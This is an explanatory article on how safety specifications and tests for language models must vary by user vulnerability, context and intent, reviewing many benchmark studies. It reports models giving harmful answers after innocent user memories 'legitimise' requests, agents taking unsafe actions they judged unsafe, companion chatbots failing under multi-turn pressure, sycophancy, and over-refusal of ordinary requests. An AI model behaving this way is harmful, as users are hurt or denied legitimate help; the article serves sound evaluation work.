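# Testing AI safety across combinations of users, contexts and intents

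## What it means to specify safety along several dimensions

Developers test the safety of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending it requests and scoring the responses. They base the scores on a safety specification, which is a written account of which responses count as unsafe. The specification can be short for some requests. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are unsafe whoever asks for them. But when people ask about money, medicine or computer security, the same answer can help one person and hurt another. A specification for these questions has to distinguish situations by who is asking, in what setting and for what purpose, and each added feature multiplies the number of situations.

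In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) distilled questions from Reddit posts, leaving out personal details. One question is how to decide "whether to pay off debt or invest when both seem important". A sensible general answer would be to keep some cash in reserve, pay off high-interest debts, invest what is left and take your time. One user profile in the study describes someone with a stable income of $185,000 a year, $85,000 in savings, a mortgage, a car loan and no credit card debt. That person can follow all or only half of this advice with little risk of harm.

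Another profile describes James, a single father of two who earns $18,000 a year from delivery driving and odd jobs, has no savings and owes $3,500 on high-interest credit cards. The researchers asked a chatbot a related question about what to do with a small inheritance, and it advised putting the full amount in savings while deciding. Savings pay about 4% and his cards charge over 20%, so leaving $3,500 in the bank for a year would cost him around $560, a week and a half of his earnings. The answer earned a safety score of 5 out of 7 for a generic user and no more than 3 for James. The low score is debatable, because the answer's next step was to pay off any debt above 7 or 8%, so the risk to James depends largely on whether he reads that far.

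In this example, vulnerability is a *dimension*, meaning a feature of a situation that can change whether a response is safe under the specification. The *levels* of a dimension are the values the specification divides it into. Kempermann and colleagues used low, medium and high levels. They had people with experience in finance and healthcare write profiles for each level, weighing money, health, social support and access to resources together. The profiles record 14 factors, from income to technical literacy, so three levels are a drastic simplification, and two people at the high level may have little in common. Someone else could have made income and health separate dimensions. If the same answer is safe for some people within a level and harmful for others, that is a reason to divide people more finely.

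A *scenario* combines one level from each dimension. For example, a highly vulnerable user might be using a general-purpose consumer chatbot to make a personal decision. Many different prompts can fit the same scenario. A *test* is one prompt or conversation, run once on the system and scored. The *judge* is the person or model that scores it.

A judge can take a user's vulnerability into account only if it sees the user's profile. Kempermann and colleagues had a language model score responses both with and without the profile, but did not validate its scores against human experts. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simplified the judge's task. It specified in advance, for each pair of a user profile and a request, whether fulfilling the request would be harmful. For example, explaining how to start a fire quickly is fine for most people but harmful for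 someone with a record of arson. The model judge then only had to decide whether the system had complied or refused, and it agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled cases. However, this scheme has no category for a careful partial answer.

Judges can also be less accurate in some scenarios than in others. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with four human annotators on a harm scale from 0 to 3. The average gap was 0.17 points for benign requests, 0.21 for malicious ones and 0.78 for those with ambiguous intent. The humans also disagreed with one another most on the ambiguous requests.

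The *harm rate* of a scenario is the probability that the judge scores a response in it as unsafe. It is a probability because prompts differ and a language model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that verdicts on the same prompt flipped between runs at a mean rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

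The term "harm rate" is slightly misleading, because it counts unsafe verdicts, and an unsafe verdict does not mean that anyone came to harm. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, notes the same limitation in its own work. Its categories cover hazards, or potential sources of harm. Assessing risk, which combines the probability of an event with its severity, would need further evidence.

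### Which features count as dimensions

A feature belongs in the specification only if changing it can change the verdict. Sometimes the change alters the consequences of the same response, as with James. At other times the feature appears in the prompt and calls for a different response. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, says that Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife but should refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister.

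This criterion can be applied to the AILuminate benchmark. Under its guidelines for financial, medical, legal and electoral advice, annotators check whether a response gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but ignore whether the advice is accurate. The same answer would therefore get the same verdict whether it was given to James or to the $185,000 earner. So vulnerability is not a dimension of that rule, although the benchmark's prompts are meant to come from malicious or vulnerable users. Intent is a dimension of the guidelines, because generic, high-level information is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent. Deployment setting is also a dimension, at least for sexual content, which may be a desired feature in one application and unacceptable in one for children.

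AILuminate's twelve hazard categories, which include violent crimes, privacy and hate, describe what would be wrong with a response, while a dimension describes the situation in which a user receives it. MLCommons keeps the two separate by first defining a use case, through the application, user personas, language or region, and then listing the hazards that matter for it. Researchers don't use the term "dimensions" consistently, however. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, uses it for toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and truthfulness, which are properties of the system's behaviour, all of which a judge could score in every scenario.

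Rephrasing a request without changing its meaning should not change what counts as a safe answer, so wording does not meet the criterion. It often changes how the system responds, though. OpenSafeIntent separates wording from intent and harm category. Each of its 115 prompt sets keeps the harm domain, the type of task and the underlying task fixed, and contains a benign version, a malicious version and a "dual-use" version that could serve either purpose. Each set also has four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. Across 20 models, 53.24% of the paraphrase sets drew only safe responses, 21.39% only unsafe ones and 25.37% a mixture. Some of the mixed results probably come from run-to-run randomness, since most of the models ran at their default temperature. Variation from wording and from randomness should both be treated as part of a scenario and included in its harm rate.

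A specification can distinguish between scenarios that look identical to the system. Claude usually can't verify who is writing or why, so Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the response that works best as a policy for all of them. If two test scenarios produce identical prompts, the system will respond to them in the same way, and only the verdicts on those responses can differ. A developer can therefore lower the harm rate for one group of users only by also changing what the other group receives.

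### The table of harm rates and three claims about it

If a specification has *d* dimensions, a scenario *s* is a list of *d* levels, one for each dimension. The table of harm rates is a function *p* that assigns each scenario a probability *p*(*s*). Testers cannot observe *p*(*s*) directly, so they estimate it from samples. The share of real use that falls in scenario *s* is *w*(*s*). These shares and the frequency of each prompt within each scenario make up the *deployment distribution*.

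A tester might want to make any of three claims about the table:

- The average harm rate, weighted by real use, is at most some limit ε: the sum of *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) over all scenarios is no greater than ε.
- The harm rate of the worst scenario is at most ε: the largest value of *p*(*s*) is no greater than ε.
- Every scenario meets its own limit at once: *p*(*s*) is no greater than ε(*s*) for every *s*.

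A system's average failure rate can be far lower than its failure rate in its worst scenario. For example, a hypothetical System A fails 0.1% of the time in every scenario. A hypothetical System B fails only when a highly vulnerable user asks a consumer chatbot about debt, but it always fails then. If that scenario makes up 0.1% of use, both systems fail 0.1% of the time on average.

| | System A | System B |
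|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in the rare scenario (0.1% of use) | 0.1% | 100% |
| Harm rate in every other scenario | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average weighted by real use | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm rate of the worst scenario | 0.1% | 100% |

Systems A and B each produce about 1,000 unsafe responses in a million conversations. System A's are spread across all kinds of users, and hardly anyone could have predicted who would get one. System B responds unsafely whenever a vulnerable person asks about debt, and never otherwise.

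A limit on the average harm rate guarantees little about rare scenarios. Every term in the weighted sum is zero or positive, so no single term *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) can exceed the limit ε, and *p*(*s*) cannot exceed ε / *w*(*s*). If ε is 0.1%, a scenario that makes up 10% of use can have a harm rate of at most 1%, but one that makes up 0.1% of use can have a harm rate of 100%. The average also depends on the pattern of use. If the debt scenario grew from 0.1% to 2% of conversations, System B's average would rise twentyfold, to 2%, while System A's would not change.

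Bounding the worst scenario and bounding every scenario are equivalent if the limit is the same everywhere, but they differ when more serious failures have stricter limits. One example from In and colleagues is a user with depression who asks how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous. A specification might tolerate one unsafe response in 1,000 to ordinary savings questions but only one in 10,000 to this user's question. System A would then satisfy a worst-scenario limit of 0.1% and still break the stricter limit for this user. Anthropic reasons similarly about misuse. It says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm, and may perform others even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. Those figures are shares of users, not harm rates, but the argument for letting the limit depend on the stakes also applies to harm rates.

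Requiring safety bounds to hold in every scenario at once is statistically stricter than requiring each to hold separately. A tester who has a separate bound for each of 20 scenarios, each correct with 95% probability, cannot be 95% sure that all 20 hold. If the errors are independent, the chance that they all do is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

Published safety scores are mostly averages, and often not averages over real use. MLCommons gives AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. The official test has 12,000 prompts, spread evenly over hazards and over two user personas, so a system can give 11 violating responses and still qualify. All 11 could fall among the 1,000 prompts in one hazard category, a rate of 1.1%, or among the roughly 500 of those written for one persona, a rate of 2.2%. The benchmark reports results by hazard, which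 would show the 1.1% rate but not whether the failures were concentrated among one kind of user.

Uppaal and colleagues measured this loss of information using two scores. Each task has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. Mean Safety is the share of all responses that are safe, and Triplet Safety is the share of tasks on which the model is safe in all three versions. A model that fails on exactly one version of every task has a Mean Safety of 67% and a Triplet Safety of zero. A model that fails on all three versions of a third of the tasks, and on no others, scores 67% on both. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had comparable Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

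Machine-learning researchers found the same problem earlier in classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes networks that are highly accurate on average but consistently fail on atypical groups. Its training method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points while keeping average accuracy high. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy on any group, which corresponds to the harm rate of the worst scenario. As a compromise, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, controlled the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size. If that size is 1% of use, System B's worst subpopulation consists of the debt scenario and nine times as much ordinary use. Its harm rate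 is 10%, compared with 0.1% for System A.

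## Evidence that user, context and intent change what is safe

The best reason to include a dimension is that the same response can be safe at one level and unsafe at another. Many experiments instead measure whether the system responds differently when a feature changes. This helps when choosing tests, but, as with wording, a change in the system's response does not make the feature a dimension.

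### User

Kempermann and colleagues kept the responses the same and changed only what the judge knew about the user. From 1,452 Reddit posts about health and 1,248 about money, they drew six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt management and home ownership. Each theme had nine user profiles, three at each level of vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile.

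The judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, estimated how likely and how severe any harm from a response would be, checked the response's safeguards, and combined these into a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Without a user profile, responses scored about 5, which counts as safe. With a low-vulnerability user's profile, the score was 5 to 6. At medium vulnerability, the score stayed at about 5 for financial advice but fell to 4 for health advice. At high vulnerability, it fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models in both domains.

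Only the profile differed between the two sets of scores, so the two-point fall must come from the profile. It is much less clear that two points is the right amount. Before writing the profiles, the professionals described the risks that unsafe advice on the theme would pose to the client, so the profiles probably contain exactly the facts that make an answer look dangerous. o3 may also mark down almost any answer once the profile describes a poor, ill and isolated user, and there are no expert scores to check this against. The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

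Users might supply the missing facts themselves, so a second study added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. Ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two rankings largely agreed, and choosing facts by one or the other made no significant difference. Even with five facts in the prompt, the score for highly vulnerable users rose only from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score without the profile. The chatbot users were predicting their own behaviour, and people may disclose more or less in a real conversation.

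A system could also ask the user for the information it needs. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models that accept images and text do this. Each of its 5,181 scenarios combines a photo, a question and a hidden user profile. For example, a food suggestion that is fine for most people may be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. The models answered directly 86 to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information. Without the profile, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 for safety, and all scored higher with it. Some of that improvement comes from the scoring, because one of its five criteria is whether the advice is tailored to the user. Sun and colleagues report that earlier research on text-only models (Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that ignoring a user's background can lead to advice that is unsafe for that person.

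A model given a user's profile may not use it. In and colleagues put one of 157 profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, into the prompt. They paired 1,507 requests with a profile that made the request harmful, and 429 with a harmless profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. They report that 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, refused an average of only 18.6% of the harmful requests and 18.4% of the harmless ones, so on average the profile made almost no difference.

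| Model | Refusals when the profile made the request harmful | Refusals when the profile was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

This benchmark cannot show how often a user's profile changes what is safe, because annotators kept only requests where they thought it did. Some of their labels are also debatable. For example, they labeled it unsafe to help someone with depression order margarita ingredients, but many people with depression would object if a chatbot refused. The case for varying the user in safety tests is strongest for personal advice, where the harm falls on the person asking and depends on their circumstances.

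### Context

Context includes the facts of the situation in which a system acts. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations for AI agents, which are systems that take actions using software tools. The situations in each pair have the same task, history and proposed action, but differ in one such fact. For example, the company's policy permits uploading a file in one situation and prohibits it in the other.

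In each pair, the changed fact concerns authorisation, an explicit rule, the effect of the action, or the scope of someone's consent, and the action takes place in a code repository, a data system or an access-control system. Each of the 12 combinations of fact and setting has 25 pairs, so no kind of fact is tied to one setting. Two annotators checked 120 pairs against five criteria, and both passed 105 of them on all five. They most often doubted whether the changed fact made the action unsafe, though both accepted that it did for 107 pairs. Facts like these belong in a specification for agents because changing one can turn an acceptable action into a violation.

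Chen and colleagues then measured how strongly six models reacted to the changed fact. They asked each model whether the action was safe, told it to either take the action or stop, or let it choose freely what to do. The table gives the difference between the safe and unsafe versions, in percentage points. A model that always got both versions right would score 100, and one that ignored the fact would score 0.

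| Model | Judging the action | Taking it or stopping | Choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions as a judge, but took 98.3% of them when it could choose freely. A model's safety judgments are therefore a poor substitute for observing its actions. No fixed correction would convert one measurement into the other, because explicit rules had a large effect on Qwen's free choices (79.6 points) and almost none on GLM's (4.4 points), although both models scored above 87 on those rules as judges. The experiment recorded only the first action and stopped before any tool ran, so it cannot show whether a model would have corrected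 itself later.

The software around a model can change its behaviour too. Developers often wrap a model in a *scaffold*, a program that calls it several times, gives it tools or splits up its task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared direct prompting with three scaffolds on six models. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Across 60,112 scored responses, a scaffold that lets the model reason and use simple tools lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, as did one that adds a critic to review the answer. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

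The 7.3-point drop may partly reflect a change in question format. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and splitting the questions into parts usually removed the answer options. In a separate experiment, turning multiple-choice items into open questions raised scores by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. The scoring method may also have affected those results, because the multiple-choice items were scored with an answer key and the open questions by a model judge.

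The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately. Opus 4.6 also helped build the testing software, which is one reason to replicate the study.

A scaffold usually does not change which answers are safe. A biased answer is just as biased whether the model wrote it in one step or five. By that criterion, the scaffold is part of the system under test and not a dimension of the specification. Developers know which scaffold is running, but they still have about as much testing to do as if it were a dimension, because shipping one model in three scaffolds means estimating three tables of harm rates.

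### Intent

An AI system cannot observe a user's intent and has to infer it from the message, the earlier conversation and perhaps some stored memories. When testers write a "malicious" prompt, they write one that reveals malice, but a criminal who words a request innocently will look like a benign user. The harm rate they measure for malicious intent therefore describes only users whose requests reveal it.

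Information about the user can also change what a model infers about intent. Gringras cites IatroBench, a benchmark in which five models gave less information about the same clinical case to a patient than to a physician. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. They sent five models the same harmful requests with and without memories of a fictional user's ordinary life, including hobbies, routines and work.

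Without memories, the models gave harmful answers to between 8.6% and 23.1% of the requests, depending on the model. With three memories per request, the rate rose for every model under all five memory systems tested. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o mini, from 23.1% to 26.8% (a relative increase of 15.8%), and the largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9% (a relative increase of 243.7%).

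When the researchers added conversations about one theme, such as money troubles, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme, so the extra text alone does not seem to be the cause. The effect also varied between users. On a harder set of requests, the largest increase was for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally. Evan, who mostly discussed daily routines, had one of the smallest. Guo and colleagues call the effect "intent legitimation", meaning that an innocent history leads the model to treat a harmful request as innocent too.

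This inference is sometimes reasonable. Someone who often goes hiking is more likely than most people to have a campfire in mind when asking about fire. But the researchers took their requests from existing safety benchmarks and counted a detailed answer as harmful regardless of the user's history. Under that standard, the memories should not have changed the model's answers. James's debts, by contrast, should change the financial advice he gets. A specification therefore needs to state which personal facts call for more caution and which, if any, permit less. Testers also cannot vary the user while holding intent fixed just by swapping profiles, because the new profile may change the intent the model infers.

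The researchers reminded GPT-4o mini not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests, and harmful answers fell by about 27% on average. With two of the three memory systems they tried, the model gave harmful answers less often than it did without any memories. This suggests the reminder made the model more cautious in general, as well as correcting its inference.

### Judging the output instead of the intent

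OpenAI has proposed a way to rely less on guessing. Its earlier training taught models to comply or refuse according to the intent that a prompt seemed to express. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained models on the safety of the response instead. Their reward for a response is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe response can earn a high reward by answering the question or by offering a useful alternative.

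OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to focus mainly on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, a model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but not targeted, actionable help.

Researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new training made responses safer when intent was ambiguous and kept safety similar for benign and malicious prompts. In a separate test, human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher on safety than o3 by 9 points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but these two released models differ in much more than their safety training.

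Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse a user who expresses a clear intent to cause harm, even when the information is high-level and otherwise allowed. The same overview of car theft is then acceptable for one user and a violation for another. A specification that follows this policy therefore cannot drop intent altogether, although doing so would cut the number of scenarios to a third if intent had benign, ambiguous and malicious levels. It can instead use two levels, based on whether the user has stated a harmful purpose. This is still simpler, because a tester can usually see the level in the prompt.

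Intent still affects how often the system fails. Yuan and colleagues report results separately for benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts. A tester who merges the three into one scenario needs to know how common each is in real use, because otherwise the scenario's harm rate will depend on whatever mixture the tester happened to write. When testers judge the output, much of the information about intent therefore belongs in the estimate of how often each kind of prompt occurs in deployment, rather than in the specification.

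Deciding which outputs are safe can also be difficult. Uppaal and colleagues sorted responses to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. Their judge scored 58% of high-level answers as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers, so leaving out details did not make answers less likely to be judged unsafe. When a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the judge scored only 19% of responses as unsafe. However, the judge agreed least with humans on ambiguous requests.

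A rule about outputs also cannot replace testing across different users. Detailed instructions for a crime are dangerous mainly because of their content, but the advice to James was risky because of his debts.

### How far judges follow the specification

A specification that distinguishes scenarios correctly can still fail in practice if the judge does not apply the distinctions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges by changing the definition of safety in the judges' instructions. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm.

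Under the new definitions, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but they changed about 5%. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy under the original policy. The judges seem to have relied mostly on the idea of safety they had learned in training, which happened to match that policy.

The judges could usually follow an unfamiliar rule if it did not conflict with that training. When only ball sports counted as unsafe, most of them classified every sports prompt correctly. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges made more than twice as many of the required changes. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still struggled with the sports rule when a prompt was harmful in the ordinary sense, getting 15 to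 45% of those cases wrong.

Extra information helped judges mainly when they didn't already have it. For English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations did not consistently help with the multilingual prompts, probably because most judges already understood the terms.

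Alloula and colleagues did not vary user profiles, but other results suggest the same weakness when profiles vary. A study by In and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect harmful content. The classifiers flagged 4.4 to 5.8% of requests that the user's profile made harmful, and 5.6 to 13.5% of requests paired with a harmless profile. In SameFact, models acting as judges also missed many of the changes that a single fact should have made.

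The judge used by Kempermann and colleagues did change its scores in response to user profiles, by two points out of seven. Perhaps the profiles matched what o3 had already learned, since most people would expect a poor or ill user to need more careful advice. A judge may respond less to a specification that asks for something less familiar. For example, a hospital might want its chatbot to give nurses dosing information that a consumer chatbot should withhold, but a judge might still mark those answers as unsafe.

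A rigid judge makes scenarios look more alike than they are. Suppose 30% of a system's responses are unsafe in one scenario, and the same responses are all safe in another. A judge that changes only a third of the verdicts that should change would show a difference of 10 percentage points instead of 30. Running more tests would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct it. A developer can check for this problem by having people label the same responses in both scenarios and counting how many of the changes in their verdicts the judge reproduces.

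## How the number of scenarios grows

Suppose a specification has three dimensions (the user's vulnerability, the deployment setting and the purpose of the request) with three levels each. Any level of vulnerability can occur in any setting, which makes 9 pairs. Each pair can occur with any purpose, which makes 27 scenarios. In general, if dimension *i* has *v*(*i*) levels, the number of scenarios for *d* dimensions is

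*N* = *v*(1) × *v*(2) × ... × *v*(*d*).

Under this product rule, adding a fourth deployment setting raises the total from 27 (3 × 3 × 3) to 36 (4 × 3 × 3). Adding a fourth dimension with three levels instead triples the total to 81. Doubling the number of levels in all three original dimensions gives 216 scenarios, while doubling the number of dimensions to six, with three levels each, gives 729.

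Test sets grow in the same way. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI agents, has 1,072 scenarios. Running each one under two sets of instructions took 2,144 runs per model, or 25,728 for 12 models. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 3,351 questions for each of 21 specialised assistants. Across three languages, that made 211,113 prompts.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev et al., 2026) uses the product rule to explain why its testing tool searches for failures instead of testing every combination. Eight features with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing each combination once would take over 22 days, and adding a ninth feature with five values would raise that to 113 days.

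| Five-level features | Combinations | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 52 minutes |
| 6 | 15,625 | 22 hours |
| 8 | 390,625 | 22.6 days |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 113 days |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1.5 years |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 39 years |

The times in the table are for tests run one after another. A developer could test eight features in 33 minutes by running 1,000 tests at once. But adding four features multiplies the work by 625, so a thousandfold increase in speed offsets only four more features. The times are also based on a single test per combination, which is far too few to estimate a harm rate.

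The features in the actual study had fewer levels. Its safety test had eight features with about three levels each on average, which gives 5,600 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing each combination once would take under eight hours. Its test of a car navigation assistant had 13 features with about 3.5 levels each on average, which gives 11,664,000 combinations, or 675 days of testing at the same speed. The study's 234,000 tests actually took more than 24 days, or about nine seconds each.

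Many of these features, such as politeness, slang and misspellings, describe only wording, so most of the 5,600 combinations are not separate scenarios in the sense used here. But the number of scenarios would grow just as fast in a specification with eight dimensions that describe more than wording.

### Counting users

A realistic description of the user is enough to make the table of scenarios very large. Kempermann and colleagues judged personal advice using user profiles with 14 factors. Three levels per factor would give 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 possible profiles, before counting the different questions users could ask. Even two levels per factor would give 16,384 profiles, far more than the 72 used in the study.

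If the system receives no information about a dimension, such as the user profiles in that study's first experiment, testers can reuse the same responses for every profile and need only new verdicts. Reusing responses saves little if each verdict needs a financial adviser or a doctor, and it stops working once users mention their circumstances, because the prompts then differ.

### Conversations, continuous features and wording

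A user who can choose among five kinds of message at each turn can take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 paths through a ten-turn conversation. Each turn counts as another five-level dimension if earlier messages can change what is safe to say later. For example, if a user mentions in the second message that a knife is for killing their sister, this should affect all later answers about knives.

However, a specification rarely has to include the whole path. It can record only whether the user has stated a harmful purpose so far, which reduces nearly ten million paths to two levels, yes or no.

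The system's behaviour can still depend on the path a conversation takes. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to play users who put pressure on ten models acting as AI companions. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. Some increase is inevitable because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. But in 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first unsafe reply came after the first turn, so a one-turn test would have missed it.

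Long conversations are also slow and expensive to run, which encourages testers to use them sparingly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, for instance, includes ten-turn conversations for only 180 scenarios.

Other dimensions, such as income and age, have no natural levels. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a guide for military testers, gives the example of air temperature, which an experiment might set at -40, 72 and 125 degrees Fahrenheit. Testers have to choose the levels, and the number they choose has a large effect on the count. Dividing each of the 14 profile factors into five levels instead of three would give 6.1 billion profiles, almost 1,300 times as many, for the same population of users.

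The number of scenarios depends on how much detail the tester uses to describe users, contexts and intents. Broad levels keep the number small, but a "low income" level that ran up to $40,000 would group James, who supports two children on $18,000, with a single person earning $36,000.

The product rule also leaves out the many prompts that fit each scenario. A 12-word question with two acceptable choices for each word has 4,096 wordings, and users can add any amount of background. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who test chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency, call the space of prompts "almost infinite". They turned 1,600 basic prompts into 33,600 just by applying templates for common attacks. Extra wordings make each rate in the table of harm rates harder to estimate, although they do not add rows.

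### Ruling out combinations and merging levels

The product rule assumes that every level of one dimension can occur with every level of the others. Where this is false, the true count is smaller. Sorokin and colleagues removed the type of food from requests for a car repair shop, and the price range from requests for hospitals. A navigation assistant with ten types of venue and eight cuisines has 80 combinations by the product rule. If only restaurants have a cuisine, there are 17 kinds of request, eight for restaurants and one for each of the nine other venue types.

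Sorokin and colleagues used no constraints like these in their safety test because they saw no clear conflicts between its features.

Dropping irrelevant features can reduce the number of scenarios far more than removing contradictions. To build CompanionSafe's user profiles, Liao and colleagues started with 23 attributes that have 170 values between them, which combine into about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ profiles. GPT-4o then picked the attributes and values relevant to each of 13 categories of harm, which cut the number by a factor of about 17 trillion, to 39,000. Removing contradictory profiles cut it by slightly less than half, to 20,725, and the researchers sampled 1,300 of these.

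Both steps can discard users who matter, leaving testers with no harm rates for them. The researchers' example of a contradiction is a school-age child who is married. Such marriages are rare but do happen, and a married child who confides in an AI companion needs an especially careful answer. GPT-4o also kept gender identity only for the hate speech category, so the benchmark cannot show whether companions make more unwanted sexual remarks to women than to men.

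Testers can also merge levels. This is harmless if the levels lead to the same verdict for every combination of values on the other dimensions, but that condition is hard to meet. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, medium vulnerability lowered the safety scores for health advice but not for financial advice, so a tester might merge low and medium vulnerability for finance only. Two topics with three vulnerability levels each would then make five scenarios instead of six.

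To find out by testing that two levels *never* differ, a tester would have to compare them in every combination of the other dimensions, which is the work that merging is supposed to avoid. The specification can make this easier. If it states that the deployment setting matters only for sexual content, a tester can merge all settings for every other topic. As with merged levels of intent, the tester then needs to know how common each setting is in real use.

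More practically, Goh and colleagues suggest keeping a distinction only if it leads to a different remedy. Their agency separates discriminatory language from hate speech because the first may call for a warning and the second for an immediate ban. The rule keeps a list of risks short enough to maintain. However, two kinds of user might need the same remedy but face very different rates of harm, and a developer who merged them could not tell which group needed it more urgently.

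### Restricting the specification to one application

Deciding what the system is for gives a larger reduction. Fixing a dimension at one level divides the number of scenarios by the number of levels it had, and choosing a single application can fix several dimensions at once. It can also make whole categories of harm less important. Goh and colleagues point out that an aerospace parts manufacturer may not worry much about hateful content from its chatbot but should worry about incorrect technical answers. The priorities are reversed for a virtual companion.

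Their own list covers three categories of risk for government chatbots: undesirable content, political content and specialised advice. They divide specialised advice into legal, financial and medical, so that testers can skip the tests that don't apply to a given application. For example, a chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical topics, so they would not mark it down for that.

Makers of self-driving cars call this kind of restriction an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as certain types of road and weather. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes the same approach for general AI models, arguing that they have so many applications that evaluating their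 safety is intractable without such a domain. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving a vehicle for every possible purpose.

Assessing each use separately does not by itself reduce the total number of scenarios. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, such as law and conservation, and 19 protected characteristics, such as age and disability, which make 323 pairs. An assessment of legal uses alone covers only 19 pairs, but a developer who offers the model in all 17 areas needs 17 such assessments, or 323 pairs in total. That number falls only if the developer gives up some uses. Dividing the work does let specialists assess each area, and it shows which uses nobody has assessed.

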